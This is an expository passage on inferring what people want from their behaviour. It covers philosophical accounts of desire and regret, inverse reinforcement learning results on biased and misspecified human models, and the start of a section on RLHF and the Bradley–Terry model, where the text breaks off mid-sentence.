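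Her limit excludes parts of the greedy account, such as the bare desire to miss a train by a minute. It allows a desire for crisps, because everyone understands the appeal of a pleasant taste. It is also much weaker than charity, because if the man says that he loves the smell of mud, his want becomes intelligible even to people who would never share it.

No behaviour could refute Anscombe's claim. If the man fetched a saucer of mud every day and could never say what he liked about it, an observer who accepted her view would call this a compulsion and attribute it to the planner. If she is wrong, and some people want things without liking anything about them, the observer will mistake a real desire for an error, and a machine relying on that account would try to cure him of the desire instead of helping him satisfy it.

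Lewis's principles are hard to refute for a different reason. He regards them as the common-sense theory that defines words such as "belief" and "desire". Evidence about Karl could show that he has no desires at all, but not that he has desires that violate the principles wholesale. The theory's factual claim is that nearly every human being has some set of beliefs and desires that fits the theory.

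Charity can still lead to mistakes about a person whose basic values differ from the interpreter's, because the interpreter will credit him with values he doesn't have and treat his actual ones as errors. Lewis answers the complaint that what Karl ought to want is only our opinion by saying that we could hardly go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair reply for a single interpreter, but it is less reassuring when a machine serves millions of people and its builders' opinions decide which of their users' choices count as errors.

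### What people regret

Lewis thought a principle should connect Karl's desires to what he says, like the one for beliefs, but he did not see how to state it. Armstrong has suggested assuming that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about a person's reward, which could fill this gap. Regret here has its everyday meaning, not the technical sense of lost reward used in earlier sections.

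This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it separates accounts that predict the same behaviour. Armstrong notes that one can build it into the prior or apply it as an extra update after each observation. The two methods are equivalent, though sometimes only one is practical to compute.

In one example, a person has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone as a gift. She says she is happy when she gets the sword and unhappy when she gets the phone. She may prefer the sword and be telling the truth. But a reward function can also assign value to the act of speaking, so she may prefer the phone and enjoy saying the opposite. Assuming that her stated regret is truthful rules out the second explanation.

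It leaves a stranger account, in which she wants the sword, also wants to lie about it, and botches the lie every time. To exclude this, Armstrong lets her influence which gift she gets. If she works to get the sword and then says that she is pleased with it, the strange account needs a planner that is competent at obtaining swords but hopeless at lying, which is more complicated than a planner that is competent at both. Over many variations of the experiment, an observer who prefers simple explanations would favour the account in which she is rational and honest. So simplicity does help once the observer takes expressions of regret at face value.

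Taking expressions of regret at face value is often a mistake. People also misstate other feelings, as when someone opens a present in front of the elderly relative who chose it and says she is delighted, whether or not she is. Armstrong acknowledges that expressed regret can be assumed genuine only in some contexts, and that a long list of exceptions would undo the assumption's advantage of simplicity. He suggests looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body, or asking people which of their regrets are genuine, though asking requires assuming that they answer correctly. He also warns against relying on regret alone, because a machine might then just try to minimise it.

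Sincere regret can be mistaken too. People regret sensible bets that happened to lose, and someone with a strict upbringing may regret every pleasure. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a disorder that makes people regret whatever they choose. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that Tom regrets whatever he chooses for his afternoon snack, and that otherwise he regrets crisps every time he eats them if he prefers fruit and never if he prefers crisps. However many times he eats crisps and regrets it, the probability of those regrets is 1 if he prefers fruit and ¼ if he prefers crisps, so their combined weight in favour of fruit stays at log 4, or about 1.4.

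An observer could test for this by getting Tom to take fruit one afternoon. If he regretted that too, it would undercut all his earlier regrets as evidence of what he wants. Behaviour can therefore give an observer reason to distrust a particular person's regrets, if the observer already assumes that genuine regret depends on what the person chose. Armstrong treats the general assumption that regrets can be trusted as part of the definition of a person's reward, so behaviour cannot be evidence against it. He thinks we should use our own judgement to decide whether this gives a good definition, and his answer is "kinda".

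### An attempt to learn people's errors from data

By 2019, neural networks had learned many things from data that engineers used to specify by hand. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether these networks could also learn people's biases.

In one example, a graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Under the Boltzmann rule, an observer can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A more specific model can do worse if it is wrong. An observer who assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on this might delete her draft so she could enjoy writing it again.

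Shah and colleagues needed a planner that a program could adjust, so they used a value iteration network. This is a neural network whose layers imitate a standard method of computing the best policy by repeatedly updating the value of each state from the values of the states it leads to. The program compares the network's choices with the person's and makes small changes to bring them closer together. It can change the planner alone, the rewards alone, or both at once.

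In each version, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. Taken literally, this excludes nothing, because a single planner could contain a separate instruction for every environment. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah said that he could not formally define "the same". His program used a single network for all environments, and such networks tend to learn simple rules, so the assumption amounted to a preference for simplicity. Shah and colleagues combined it with one of two other assumptions.

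One assumption was that the observer knows what the person wants in some environments. The program learned a model of the person's planning from 7,000 policies with known rewards, then held that model fixed and inferred the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. The alternative assumption was that the person is close to optimal. In this case the program had none of the person's rewards. It first trained its planning model to imitate a simulated optimal agent in 7,000 environments, then adjusted the model and the rewards together to fit 8,000 of the person's policies.

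All the people were simulated. They moved around 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties, and they had some chance of slipping sideways on each move. One type planned optimally and five had biases. The naive and sophisticated types discounted hyperbolically, as Alice and Beth did. The short-sighted type could plan only a few steps ahead. The overconfident type underestimated the chance of slipping and walked too close to penalties, and the underconfident type took needless detours. Shah and colleagues also made a noisy version of each type, which chose by the Boltzmann rule. They scored each inferred reward function by how much true reward an optimal planner would collect by pursuing it, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns below are averages of the scores they report for each type.

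| Method | Six types without noise | Six noisy types | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network that assumes the Boltzmann rule | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Exact planner that assumes near-perfect choice | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

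On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming either of the usual models, but most of the gain seems to have come from learning how noisy a person was. An observer who knew only that, and assumed optimal behaviour for the types without noise and the Boltzmann rule for the others, would have averaged 85.7. Learning the biases as well added one to four points. This helped most clearly with the noisy hyperbolic discounters. When the program knew some of the rewards, it scored about 99 per cent with them, compared with about 76 per cent for the network that assumed the Boltzmann rule.

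The network also limited the results, because it could only approximate good planning. For an optimal person, an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent and the learned planner with some known rewards scored 86.9. The exact planner also did better than both learned planners for all five biased types without noise, although it ignored their biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. This holds for people who make no random errors, but for the noisy types the exact planner did far worse than the learned ones.

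The task also let a program score well by finding the most valuable square and staying there, even if the program was wrong about everything else the person wanted.

Shah and colleagues also removed the near-optimal start and let the program fit the planner and the rewards freely. The score fell from 86.4 per cent to 2.6 per cent, about what a random reward function would get. Yet when the researchers moved the walls, the program predicted 72.4 per cent of an optimal person's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started near optimal. One would expect this from the no-free-lunch theorem, since a good prediction needs only a planner and a reward function that fit each other.

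If either of these extra assumptions is false, behaviour may not reveal it. Suppose an experimenter tells a man to collect blue tiles and he keeps stopping at red ones. A program that treats the instruction as his known reward will learn that he has a bias towards red. If he in fact likes red tiles, the program will discount that liking in every new environment where he shows it. Filan points out a case where knowing part of someone's reward is more realistic. If people want lottery tickets at all, and value gambles by their expected utility, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to them as one.

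The near-optimal assumption only sets where the program starts, so enough contrary behaviour will move the planner away from it. But the same behaviour could equally change the rewards, and the data do not determine which should change. The assumption worked least well for the noisy hyperbolic discounters, on which the program scored 76 and 77 per cent. Its strength also depended on incidental details such as how long training lasted. Shah told Filan that the approach was the first he had thought of, and agreed that penalising departures from the optimal planner might have been easier to control.

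By then he had also become more sympathetic to the Boltzmann rule. He thought a model of human choice mainly needs to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, though he still expected the rule to lead to wrong inferences when people make systematic mistakes.

### A limit on the size of the error

More recent work has mostly made narrower assumptions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume a declared limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses on average through mistakes, but nothing about what kind of mistakes they make. The observer keeps every reward function under which the demonstrator stays within that limit and rejects the rest. When several demonstrators want the same thing, the observer keeps only the reward functions under which all of them stay within their limits.

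For example, suppose two drivers each lose one point per minute of travel, and the observer wants to know how many points, *c*, they lose by paying a toll. The first driver takes a free road for 30 minutes when a toll road would take 20, so if *c* is below 10, she ends up 10 − *c* points worse off by not paying. The second pays a toll to save 5 minutes, so if *c* is above 5, he ends up *c* − 5 points worse off by paying. If neither driver's choice is ever more than 4 points worse than the best option, *c* must be at least 6 and at most 9. If *c* is actually 7, both drivers made a mistake, but their choices still gave the observer a lower and an upper bound on *c*.

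Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of reward functions that remain possible. If the demonstrators vary enough, this set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even if none of them is near optimal. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which a method based on the Boltzmann rule, with each β set from the same limits, picks a reward function that stays wrong by a fixed amount however good the data become.

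Under this assumption, a choice either eliminates a hypothesis or has no effect on it, so repeating the choice does not strengthen the evidence, whereas under the Boltzmann rule it does. If the smoker's mistakes may leave her as much as *d* worse off per evening, the hypothesis that she prefers abstaining by *d* remains possible no matter how many evenings she smokes.

The limit has to come from something other than the person's behaviour, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure how much reward her mistakes lose her without already knowing what she wants. The limit also depends on the scale of the rewards, which Kim and colleagues fix by making the rewards add up to 1.

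In the drivers' case, their choices could rule out the limits. If the observer had allowed each driver a loss of only 1 point, *c* would have to be both at least 9 and at most 6. This contradiction arises only because the observer already knows what a minute is worth. In Kim and colleagues' general setting, a reward function that values everything equally satisfies any limit, so the set of reward functions that fit is never empty. They add conditions to avoid choosing such a reward function.

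A limit that is too generous leaves the observer with many candidates, but one that is too strict can exclude the correct one. If *c* is really 5, the first driver lost 5 points, so a declared limit of 4 rules out the true value. Later demonstrators cannot restore it, because each demonstration can only remove candidates.

### A person who is still learning what she likes

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* lets a person be wrong about her own reward for a while. In the model that uses the Boltzmann rule, she acts on her current estimate of how much she likes each option, and the average error of that estimate must shrink towards zero.

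An observer can then count how often she has chosen each option and find the rewards that would produce those frequencies under the Boltzmann rule. Suppose a film viewer's reward for thrillers is 1 higher than for comedies, and β is 1. She chooses evenly between them for the first 100 films, and after that she knows her taste and picks thrillers 73 per cent of the time. This method would estimate the difference in reward as 0.89 after 1,000 films and 0.99 after 10,000. The paper proves that the method's average error also goes to zero, provided that the observer already knows β and the sum of the rewards.

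No finite record could strictly refute the assumption, because her estimate might still converge later. But if her tastes kept swinging for years, that would be good evidence that she was not steadily discovering a fixed reward.

The paper also assumes that the person sees the true reward of each choice after making it. This is reasonable for films but much less so for cigarettes, whose worst effects may take decades to appear. If a smoker's estimate of how much she likes smoking settles on the wrong value, the observer's method will converge on that value too, and he will mistake her estimate for how much she actually likes it.

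### A restricted list of rewards

Lewis's charity limits what Karl can want but lets him make mistakes. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, make a similar division for a program that learns to answer questions from examples. They assume that the reward function belongs to a known and fairly small class, and let the demonstrator behave in any way. The usual approach instead assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to such a class.

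Joshi and colleagues argue that it is easier to describe a correct solution to a maths problem than to describe how particular students write theirs. Suppose a test has ten questions with three correct answers each. One reward function describes this test, but a student who always answers correctly might use any one, two or all three of the answers to each question, which makes seven possible choices per question. Even if she picks among her chosen answers with equal probability, she could have any of 7¹⁰ policies, or about 280 million. Joshi and colleagues show that when the demonstrator is optimal, restricting the rewards is a strictly weaker assumption than restricting the policies.

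They also show that the standard method, which chooses the policy under which the demonstrations are most probable, can fail under this weaker assumption. Their method produces answers nearly as good as the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator is optimal, the number of examples the method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of reward functions on the list, so squaring the number of reward functions doubles the number of examples required.

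The method guarantees only that the program will do about as well as the demonstrator, whichever reward function on the list is the true one. It avoids the no-free-lunch theorem because this guarantee does not require identifying the reward function. A program that learned from a very poor demonstrator could do just as poorly and still meet the guarantee. For Tom, it would be enough to offer crisps and fruit as often as he takes them in the same circumstances, which would serve him as well as his own choices do, including his lapses.

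If the observer assumes only that the reward function is on a certain list, no set of answers can contradict him, because the demonstrator may behave in any way. If he also assumes that she is optimal, her answers contradict his assumptions when no reward function on the list counts them all as correct. He still won't know whether she made a mistake or the list leaves out her reward function.

If the true reward function is missing from the list, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, a teacher might want proofs that are correct and that her pupils can follow. A program whose list covers only correctness could learn to write proofs that are as correct as hers but that none of her pupils can follow.

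## What a wrong human model does to the inferred desire

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that data from real people differ observably from data generated by the standard models of human choice, and they think nobody will ever write a model with no errors. An observer therefore needs to know how wrong his model can be before it leads him to infer the wrong desire.

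### When a wrong model does no harm

Skalse and Abate treat a human model as a function from rewards to policies, like Armstrong and Mindermann's planner. Let *f* be the model the observer assumes and *g* the way the person really chooses. A person with reward function R* then follows the policy g(R*), and an observer with unlimited data settles on some reward function R_H for which

f(R_H) = g(R*)

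The error in *f* does no harm if R_H is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. On the looser one, two reward functions are equivalent if the same policies are optimal under both. On the stricter one, they must rank all policies, good and bad, in the same order. The model *f* is robust to misspecification with *g* if, for every pair of reward functions,

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies R₁ ≡ R₂

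where ≡ means "equivalent". The definition also requires that *f* and *g* differ, that *f* would give an equivalent reward function if it were correct, and that the person never behaves in a way that *f* makes impossible.

They prove that such an *f* is robust to *g* exactly when the person always acts as *f* predicts for someone with equivalent wants. For example, if an observer assumes the smoker's brother has a β of 1 when it is really 2, the observer will exaggerate the strength of his preferences but get their order right.

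### The three standard models

A model that assumes perfectly optimal choice makes no allowance for error. Under this model, two reward functions predict the same behaviour only if they have the same optimal policies, so any departure from the predicted behaviour is evidence for a reward function with different optimal policies. Even when the model is correct, it cannot be used to infer how the person ranks suboptimal policies.

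Assuming the Boltzmann rule leaves more room for error about how the person chooses. In problems with several steps, the rule is that a person in state *s* takes action *a* with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where *Q* is the total reward from taking *a* now and acting optimally afterwards. An observer who assumes this rule still finds the right optimal policies if the person takes every action with some probability and, in every state, takes the best actions most often. The observer gets the whole ranking of policies right only if the person follows the Boltzmann rule and the observer is wrong about nothing except β.

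The third model, maximum causal entropy, describes a person who also values unpredictability in her own choices. She maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ( R(sₜ, aₜ) + αH(π(sₜ)) ) ]

where *H* is the entropy of her choice in a state, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and α is the weight she gives it. Suppose one canteen has a single dish worth 1 and another has ten dishes worth 0.9 each. With α = 1 and no discounting, she goes to the second canteen about 90 per cent of the time, although the best dish is in the first. An observer who assumed the Boltzmann rule would conclude that the second canteen has the better food.

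| Assumed model | Finds the right optimal policies if | Ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | The model is exactly right | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann rule | The best actions are always the most probable | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | A condition holds that Skalse and Abate found hard to put intuitively | Only α is wrong |

Skalse and Abate place maximum causal entropy between the other two in robustness.

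The Boltzmann rule allows for any amount of random error, but not for a temptation that a person usually gives in to, such as the smoker's urge to smoke if she really wants to abstain.

Ghosal and colleagues found that setting β too high did real harm, but their program had little data and could not rescale the rewards to make up for a wrong β. Their finding is therefore consistent with Skalse and Abate's result on β.

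### A slightly wrong discount factor

With any of the three models, assuming the wrong discount factor can make the inferred reward wrong. This is because potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps, leaves behaviour unchanged only when the amounts moved cancel out, and which amounts cancel out depends on the discount factor.

Suppose that every Sunday a woman either goes straight home or climbs a hill first. Compared with going home, the climb has a reward of *a*, and the view from the top has a reward of *b* one step later, so the walk is worth a + γb to her. She climbs the hill on 73 per cent of Sundays, so an observer who knows that β is 1 can infer that a + γb = 1. The table gives three reward functions with invented numbers.

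| What she wants | Climb | View | Value of the walk if γ = 0.90 | Value of the walk if γ = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly enjoys the climb | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hates the climb, loves the view | −89 | 100 | 1 | −1 |
| Loves the climb, hates the view | 89 | −100 | −1 | 1 |

If her discount factor is 0.88, her behaviour fits the first and third rows, but an observer who assumes 0.90 will think it fits the first and second. If she loves the climb and hates the view, he may conclude that she hates the climb and loves the view. A machine that relied on his conclusion might take her up by cable car, giving her the view without the climb.

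A mistake about what the person's actions lead to can be just as damaging. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe a grid with slippery ground, where someone who steps right is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward function might give 1 for each landing, and another −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for stepping right on slippery ground, so behaviour there cannot distinguish them. On firm ground, where the person always lands directly to the right, the first rewards the step and the second penalises it. An observer who thinks the ground is firm, when the person is allowing for slips, could infer the opposite of what the person wants.

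### How far off is the inferred reward?

In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct results, but their standards of equivalence could not distinguish small errors from large ones. Their 2024 paper replaces these standards with a distance between reward functions:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ s(R₁) − s(R₂) ‖

Here *s(R)* is a standardised version of *R*, computed by removing everything that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, and then scaling the result to length 1.

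Suppose Tom's office adds nuts to the crisps and fruit, and Tom's rewards for crisps, fruit and nuts are 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting the average gives 1, 0 and −1, and scaling gives 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Rewards of 20, 10 and 0 standardise to the same values, so their distance from Tom's is 0. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 reverse his order, so their distance is 1, the maximum. Rewards of 2, 0 and 1 keep his favourite but swap the other two, and their distance is 0.5.

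When the distance between two reward functions is small, a machine pursuing one is guaranteed not to lose much by the standard of the other. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, or if he is wrong about the effects of any action. They call 0.5 very large and describe it as the distance between nearly orthogonal, or unrelated, reward functions. By their formula, orthogonal reward functions are about 0.71 apart, but 0.5 is still a serious error.

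They also consider a person whose behaviour always stays close to what the model predicts. If the model is continuous, meaning that small changes in reward produce small changes in behaviour, it cannot guarantee any distance below 1. Suppose the smoker prefers smoking by only 0.01. With β = 1 she smokes on 50.25 per cent of evenings. If she preferred abstaining by 0.01, she would smoke on 49.75 per cent, so a deviation of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

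Skalse and Abate are not very worried by such cases by themselves, since few people care so little about everything. But the result still holds if every reward function must have a certain size, because potential shaping can account for nearly all of that size without affecting behaviour.

Skalse and Abate conclude that it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee accurate inferences about real people. This conclusion concerns the worst case, since a single bad pair of reward functions rules out the guarantee, however implausible the pair. Few people would believe that the walker's climb and view are worth 89 and −100. If the observer knew that each was worth between −5 and 5, an error of 0.02 in the discount factor would change the value of the walk by at most 0.1, which could reverse his conclusion only if she was almost indifferent. They accept that restricting the possible reward functions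 can help, provided that the true one is still among them.

### Two theorems about small errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward by one or more numbers θ. The observer picks the value θ̃ that makes the recorded choices most probable under his model, and his error is the squared distance between θ̃ and the true value θ*. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

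D(π* ‖ π̃) = Σ π*(a | s) log [ π*(a | s) / π̃(a | s) ]

Here π* is how the person actually chooses and π̃ is how the model predicts she chooses. The divergence is the average weight of evidence that one of her choices provides for the true human model over the assumed one. When the divergence is small, the observer needs many choices to notice that his model is wrong.

Their pessimistic theorem covers actions that vary continuously, such as setting a dimmer switch anywhere between 0 and 1. Take any assumed model, any set of recorded choices and any ε, however small. There is then a way the person might really choose that stays within ε of the model in every state and for every reward, and makes each recorded choice her most probable one, but for which

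‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ max ‖θ − θ′‖²

The maximum is over all pairs of possible rewards, so the error is more than half the largest possible.

In their example, applied here to a dimmer, the person follows the Boltzmann rule with one exception. If she likes the dark, she is a billion times more likely than the rule predicts to choose a setting in a tiny interval near full brightness. The interval is so narrow that she still almost never chooses a setting in it, and the observer's model, which omits this exception, is almost identical to the correct one. But if the only recorded choice falls inside the interval, the observer's model gives it a weight of about 1 in favour of her liking bright light, while the correct model gives it a weight of about 20 in favour of her liking the dark.

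Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded choices. Their optimistic theorem excludes such quirks by assuming that the true and assumed policies are strongly log-concave, meaning that for some positive *c*,

log π(a | s; θ′) ≤ log π(a | s; θ) + ∇log π(a | s; θ) · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

The log-probability of a choice, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, so it can have only one peak. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never make them prefer vanilla.

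The condition can fail even in simple cases. In the paper's three-by-three grid, going up from the centre is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The log-probability of going up therefore falls and then rises as θ increases.

When the condition holds, the expected error is at most proportional to the divergence:

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) E[ D(π* ‖ π̃) ]

The expectation on the left is over the data the person might produce, and the one on the right is over the states she visits.

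Suppose the smoker's preference for smoking, θ, is 1, so she smokes on 73 per cent of evenings. The observer's model predicts 70 per cent for someone with her preference. With unlimited data, he will infer a θ of about 1.15. If he knows that θ is between −2 and 2, the theorem guarantees that his error is at most about 0.22.

At one point, the published proof mistakenly treats the recorded choices as if they came from a person with the inferred reward θ̃ instead of the true reward θ*. With unlimited data, however, a simpler argument gives the same bound. The assumed model fits the data better at θ̃ than at θ*, but by no more than the divergence, so log-concavity ensures that θ̃ and θ* are close. This argument requires only the assumed model to be log-concave, which the observer can check without knowing how the person really chooses.

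Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases. If the person and the model differ only in their discount factors, γ* and γ̃, it is at most

2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / [ (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*) ]

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. This shows that the divergence shrinks with the error, but not that it is small. In their own gridworlds, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit would be about 670, which is too high to be of any practical use.

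### Tests on grids, a lunar lander and ten people

Their experiments, also from 2022, are better evidence that small errors are usually harmless. In three eight-by-four gridworlds, a simulated person could head past lava to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal, and considered 64 values between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping and were too keen on the goal, while others were short-sighted and too keen on the waypoint. In both cases, the error in the inferred value was small when the divergence was small, and grew less than proportionally with it.

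Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and others had not finished learning the game. The observer had to infer the pad's position from 10,000 recorded observations, and the researchers repeated each test with ten datasets.

The researchers then recorded ten real people playing a version with simpler controls, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The observer's model mixed this imitation with a near-optimal player. As the imitation's share increased, the observer inferred the pad's position more accurately.

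This is encouraging, but the mixture improved by including more of the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Psychologists cannot improve a model of human choice that directly, and fixing one error can expose another that it had been cancelling out. In every test, the observer also had to infer only one number within a known range.

### Why the two groups disagree

Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the ordinary distance between reward functions. By that measure, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 are far from rewards of 200, 100 and 0, though both lead to the same choices. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 are very close to their negatives, which lead to the opposite choices. A small error in Hong and colleagues' sense therefore doesn't guarantee that a machine will do what the person wants.

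The groups also differ in what they assume the observer can learn. Hong and colleagues assume that the reward is identifiable, which they admit is a strong assumption. Skalse and Abate reply that it is false in most real cases. This difference probably explains most of the disagreement about the discount factor. Suppose the observer already knows that the walker's climb has a reward of −8, but doesn't know the reward of the view. If he assumes a discount factor of 0.90, he will infer that the view is worth 10. If her discount factor is really 0.88, the view is worth 10.2. The same mistake about the discount factor could reverse his conclusion when he knew neither reward, but now it makes his estimate wrong by only about 2 per cent.

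The hopeful result therefore applies when the observer already knows most of what the person wants. This may be realistic for a game with one unknown, but to infer everything a person wants, the observer has to fill in the missing knowledge with assumptions like those of Lewis or the economists.

### Biases that reveal more than good choices do

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared the effects of different biases on inference. They started from the Bellman update, the step repeated in the planning method that Shah and colleagues' network imitated:

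V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The Bellman equation sets the value of a state to the reward from the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. Chan and colleagues produced biases by changing one part of this equation at a time.

| Part changed | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| Choosing the maximum | Random errors, as in the Boltzmann rule |
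| Probabilities of outcomes | Optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control |
| Reward | Diminishing sensitivity to gains and losses, with losses counting for more or less than gains |
| Adding rewards up | Caring mainly about the most intense moment |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting |

In one study, researchers simulated people with each of several biases in 20 random environments. They gave the observer the correct model of the person and up to 30 recorded steps of behaviour. They expected optimal behaviour to be the easiest to learn from, but at some strength, every bias except the one that changed the reward allowed better inference than optimal behaviour did. Because the comparison used each bias at its most helpful strength, it shows that biases can be informative but doesn't show that people's actual biases are.

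Biased behaviour can reveal more about what a person wants than optimal behaviour does, because it may vary with her wants where optimal behaviour stays the same. Suppose one action has a reward of θ, a positive whole number, and the other has a reward of 0. An optimal person always takes the first action, so her behaviour does not reveal θ. A person who follows the Boltzmann rule takes it more often when θ is larger, so an observer who knows β can work out θ from how often she does.

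Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging into a lane between two slower cars. The driver gave one of four weights to keeping up speed, and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. Learning which weight the driver used would give the observer log 4, or about 1.39, nats of information.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained | Similarity of inferred and true rewards (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|
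| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. The more short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and this revealed that they cared about it. The last column comes from a separate method, which the researchers started at the true rewards. Its high scores are therefore less impressive, and its low score is more surprising.

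These benefits depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer instead assumed the Boltzmann rule with β = 10, his inferences could be worse than if he had ignored the behaviour and kept his prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person can see only the reward at the bottom and goes to it. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the reward at the top can't be much larger. But she would have gone to the bottom whatever the top reward was worth, so her short-sightedness is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it stops her choice from being evidence about the top reward.

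An approximate model of the bias was often enough for the observer to do better than with the Boltzmann rule. In many cases he did so when he knew the kind of bias but not its strength. He did so even when he confused two forms of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and discounting too steeply. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' finding that better human models give better inferences.

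All the people in these experiments were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that researchers can check an inference about a real person only if they know what that person wants. If the researchers relied on the person's own reports for this and misunderstood the biases in those reports, they would never discover their mistake.

### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020) and, according to Skalse and Abate, found that its consequences can be catastrophic.

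Suppose a woman chooses her afternoon snack by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. She would value fruit at 3, crisps at 1 and nothing at 0, but the office keeps its fruit in a cupboard she has never opened, so she takes crisps on 73 per cent of afternoons and nothing on the rest. An observer who thinks she knows about the fruit compares two hypotheses, that fruit is worth 3 to her and that it is worth −3. He counts each afternoon's choice, whether crisps or nothing, as a weight of 1.8 in favour of −3. After ten afternoons the total is 18, enough to make him practically certain that she dislikes fruit. The correct weight is zero, because her choices can't reflect how she values an option she doesn't know she has. A machine that relied on his conclusion would stop buying fruit, and she would never get the chance to correct the mistake.

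Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness excludes this case, because under the Boltzmann rule every available option has some chance of being chosen. They suggest that most sensible programs would treat an action that never occurs as merely improbable. In this example, that would lead the program to the wrong conclusion.

### Acting without settling on one reward function

Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred reward functions carefully, combining IRL with other sources of data, and using planning methods that allow for errors in the inferred reward. One such method would keep every reward function that fits the behaviour and choose the action whose worst regret across them is smallest. When all these functions favour the same action, there is no need to work out which one is correct.

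When the reward functions that fit a person's choices disagree about what to do, the result depends heavily on which ones are included. Miriam's choices fit both a fear of flu and a love of injections. Suppose a new strain makes the vaccine useless. If she fears flu, vaccinating her leaves her worse off by 1, because the needle is unpleasant. If she loves injections, not vaccinating her leaves her worse off by 5. A machine that minimised its worst-case regret would give her the useless injection, because it would give a very implausible desire the same weight as a likely one.

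This method also protects the observer only against uncertainty among the reward functions he has kept. If he assumes a discount factor of 0.90 for the walker, he keeps only the first two rows of her table. In both, taking her up by cable car is either harmless or wonderful. If she actually loves the climb and hates the view, the ride would be harmful, but he has already excluded that possibility. To guard against a wrong human model, he would also have to keep the reward functions that fit her behaviour under other plausible discount factors.

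## What an annotator's answer is evidence of

Developers of large language models rely on a model of human choice whenever they train on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators typically read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset, in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One language model said it was Jacob Zuma. Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer, perhaps because it was true, or longer, or more cautious.

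### The Boltzmann rule for two options

Developers usually train the language model in three stages. They first teach it to imitate good responses written by people. They then fit a reward model, which assigns a single number, r(x, y), to response y to prompt x. The reward model is often a language model with a new last layer that outputs this number. Finally, they adjust the original model to produce responses with higher reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

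To fit the reward model, developers need an assumption about how annotators choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

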